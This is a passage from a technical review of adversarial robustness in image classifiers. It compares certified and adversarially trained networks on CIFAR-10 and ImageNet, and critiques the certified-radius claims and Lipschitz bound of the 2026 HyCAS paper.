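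The table puts these results together. Where the attacked figure is missing, clean accuracy is still an upper bound.

| Data | Norm and size | Network | Clean | Certified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP, five layers (2020) | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench (2024) | 93.68% | | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | Curvature penalty, six layers (2024) | 56.19% | 47.16% | 48.46% |
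| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 81.7% | |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 57.0% | 41.2% | |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt (2026) | 41.0% | 22.4% | |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, standard budget | Wang (2024) | | | 71.0% |

Only the two rows at 8/255 compare a certified network with an adversarially trained one under the same conditions. The CROWN-IBP network is from 2020, so progress in ℓ∞ certification since then would narrow the gap. The best result under attack is from 2024, and later networks may have surpassed it too.

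LipNeXt's 81.7% should not be read as better than the 73.71% above it, because LipNeXt's certificates at that size cover changes of less than one grey level in ℓ∞, while the adversarially trained network was tested against changes of eight.

The mismatch is larger on ImageNet. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of 4/255 in each has an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, far beyond the usual certified radii. The difference between the 71.0% and the 41.2% is therefore not meaningful.

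### Loose proofs, costly training or weak attacks?

A loose proof accounts for very little of the 41-point difference at 8/255. Even perfect verification could not raise the CROWN-IBP network's certified accuracy above 32.64%, because attacks have succeeded on the other images.

Much of the difference is already present on clean images, of which the CROWN-IBP network classifies only 44.73% correctly. Even if it were perfectly robust on those images, its accuracy would be 29 points below the leading network's accuracy under attack. Under AutoAttack, CROWN-IBP still correctly classifies 73% of the images it got right without an attack, compared with 79% for the leading network. These shares are not fully comparable, because the images a weak classifier gets right are probably easier, but they suggest that the certified network's main problem is low clean accuracy rather than a lack of robustness.

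Training for certification is a likely cause of the low accuracy. Interval bounds are easy to keep tight only in a network that limits how much its units can respond, and this also restricts what it can learn. But the networks differ in other ways. The leading one is a very large residual network that trained on 300 million generated images. An adversarially trained 18-layer network from 2022, with no generated images mentioned in its entry, kept 52.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. Using it as a halfway point gives a rough breakdown of the difference:

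- 21.2 points separate the leading network from the 18-layer one, both of them adversarially trained.
- 19.8 points separate the attacked accuracies of the 18-layer network and the CROWN-IBP network.
- 0.4 points separate the CROWN-IBP network's attacked and certified accuracies.

The middle figure still includes differences in design and date, so it doesn't isolate how much certified training lowers clean accuracy. That loss also depends on the size of the perturbations. LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is within a point of the leading RobustBench network's, but it was trained for much smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the radius they wanted to certify, and the larger target radius lowered clean accuracy, as the table shows.

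Data may matter just as much on ImageNet. The largest LipNeXt has two billion parameters, twice as many as Wang's network, but Hu and colleagues trained it without extra images. They leave training on much larger collections of images and text for future work.

The remaining possibility is that the attacks are weak. The leading network has no certificate at 8/255, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 73.71%. The ranking gives some reason to expect a value near the top of that range. For 11 conventional adversarially trained networks, it lists a stronger evaluation that adds another attack to AutoAttack, and the extra attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

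Unusual defences fared worse. One network that passes the image through a differential equation kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% when the evaluation added perturbations computed on the network it was based on. Another, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. A small change to the leading network also made AutoAttack less reliable. Adding the MeanSparse operation raised the network's score to 75.28%, which would have put it first, but attackers who adapted the gradient calculation reduced this to 73.10%.

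Two of the entries use ideas related to the penalties discussed earlier. A 2019 network trained with a curvature penalty kept 38.50% accuracy, while a 2020 defence that regularises the Jacobian kept 0.26%. Neither has a certificate that could have been used to predict this difference.

Certifying an adversarially trained network after training has produced much lower certified accuracies than training for certification from the start, according to Mangal and colleagues. In 2023, they knew of no useful ℓ2 results from this approach on networks of the size used in the verification competition. Adversarially trained networks may well be robust, but existing proofs rely on properties that their training did not encourage.

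### Can one network do well on both?

Training against attacks can help certification, as SmoothAdv showed for smoothed classifiers. More recent work pursues both aims at once.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes HyCAS, which replaces each convolution with three parallel streams. One removes fine detail from the features, one uses spectrally normalised convolutions, and one uses random filters. Each stream also adds a copy of its output multiplied by a random mask with values between 0 and 1. The network classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the image, as in randomized smoothing.

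Dhar and colleagues measure certified accuracy and accuracy under attack in different norms. On CIFAR-10, they report a certified accuracy of 56.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 36.8% at radius 1, choosing the better of two noise levels. Their attacks, including AutoAttack, use ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 or 16/255. The paper plots both accuracies in one figure and notes the "norm mismatch" at large perturbation sizes. But the mismatch applies at every size, so the distance between the curves does not measure the gap between certified robustness and robustness under attack.

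The two sets of tests also seem to use different classifiers. On HAM10000, a set of skin images, the best accuracy without perturbations is 97.2% in the certified results but 74.6% in the attack results. On chest X-rays, the figures are 81.6% and 89.5%. One classifier can't have both accuracies on the same task and test set, so these results don't show that a single network achieves both kinds of robustness.

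The proof also has a problem. Dhar and colleagues state that a HyCAS block, or any stack of them, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. But if the mask is 1, adding the masked copy doubles the output, so two blocks in a row can multiply a change in the input by 4. They also say that one of these blocks can multiply the network's constant by up to 2, which allows a factor of 1,024 for ten blocks. If the masks average one half, ten blocks can still multiply the average output by about 58. The proposed radius, the score gap divided by 4, is safe for a constant of 2 but not for constants this large.

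This error doesn't affect certificates computed from votes with Cohen and colleagues' formula, which hold for any base classifier. But the reported radii can't plausibly all come from votes. With σ = 0.25, HyCAS's reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 8.52% at radius 2, or 8σ. Certifying that radius with Cohen and colleagues' formula would take about 10¹⁶ unanimous votes per image. If these radii come from the Lipschitz formula, they rest on the faulty bound.

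The reported gains are also less impressive when compared with other published results. Dhar and colleagues' method had higher certified accuracy than the baselines they chose, but SmoothAdv's results on CIFAR-10 are slightly better at radii 0.5 and 1. On ImageNet, HyCAS reaches 41.1% at radius 1, compared with 67.0% for the method listed earlier that uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

Under attack at 8/255 on HAM10000, HyCAS scored 67.8% and the next-best defence scored 64.7%. The standard deviation over five training runs was more than 3 points for each, so the 3.1-point lead could be chance. Dhar and colleagues credit the changing random masks and filters with resisting longer attacks, but randomness can produce the same effect by hiding useful gradients from the attack.

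The certified ℓ2 radii can be converted to ℓ∞, the norm used for the attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 is needed to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With σ = 0.5, the reported certified accuracy of HyCAS is 23.4% at radius 1.5 and 12.5% at radius 2. Even if all those certificates are valid, they guarantee between 12.5% and 23.4% accuracy at 8/255, less than the 32.24% of the CROWN-IBP network from 2020.
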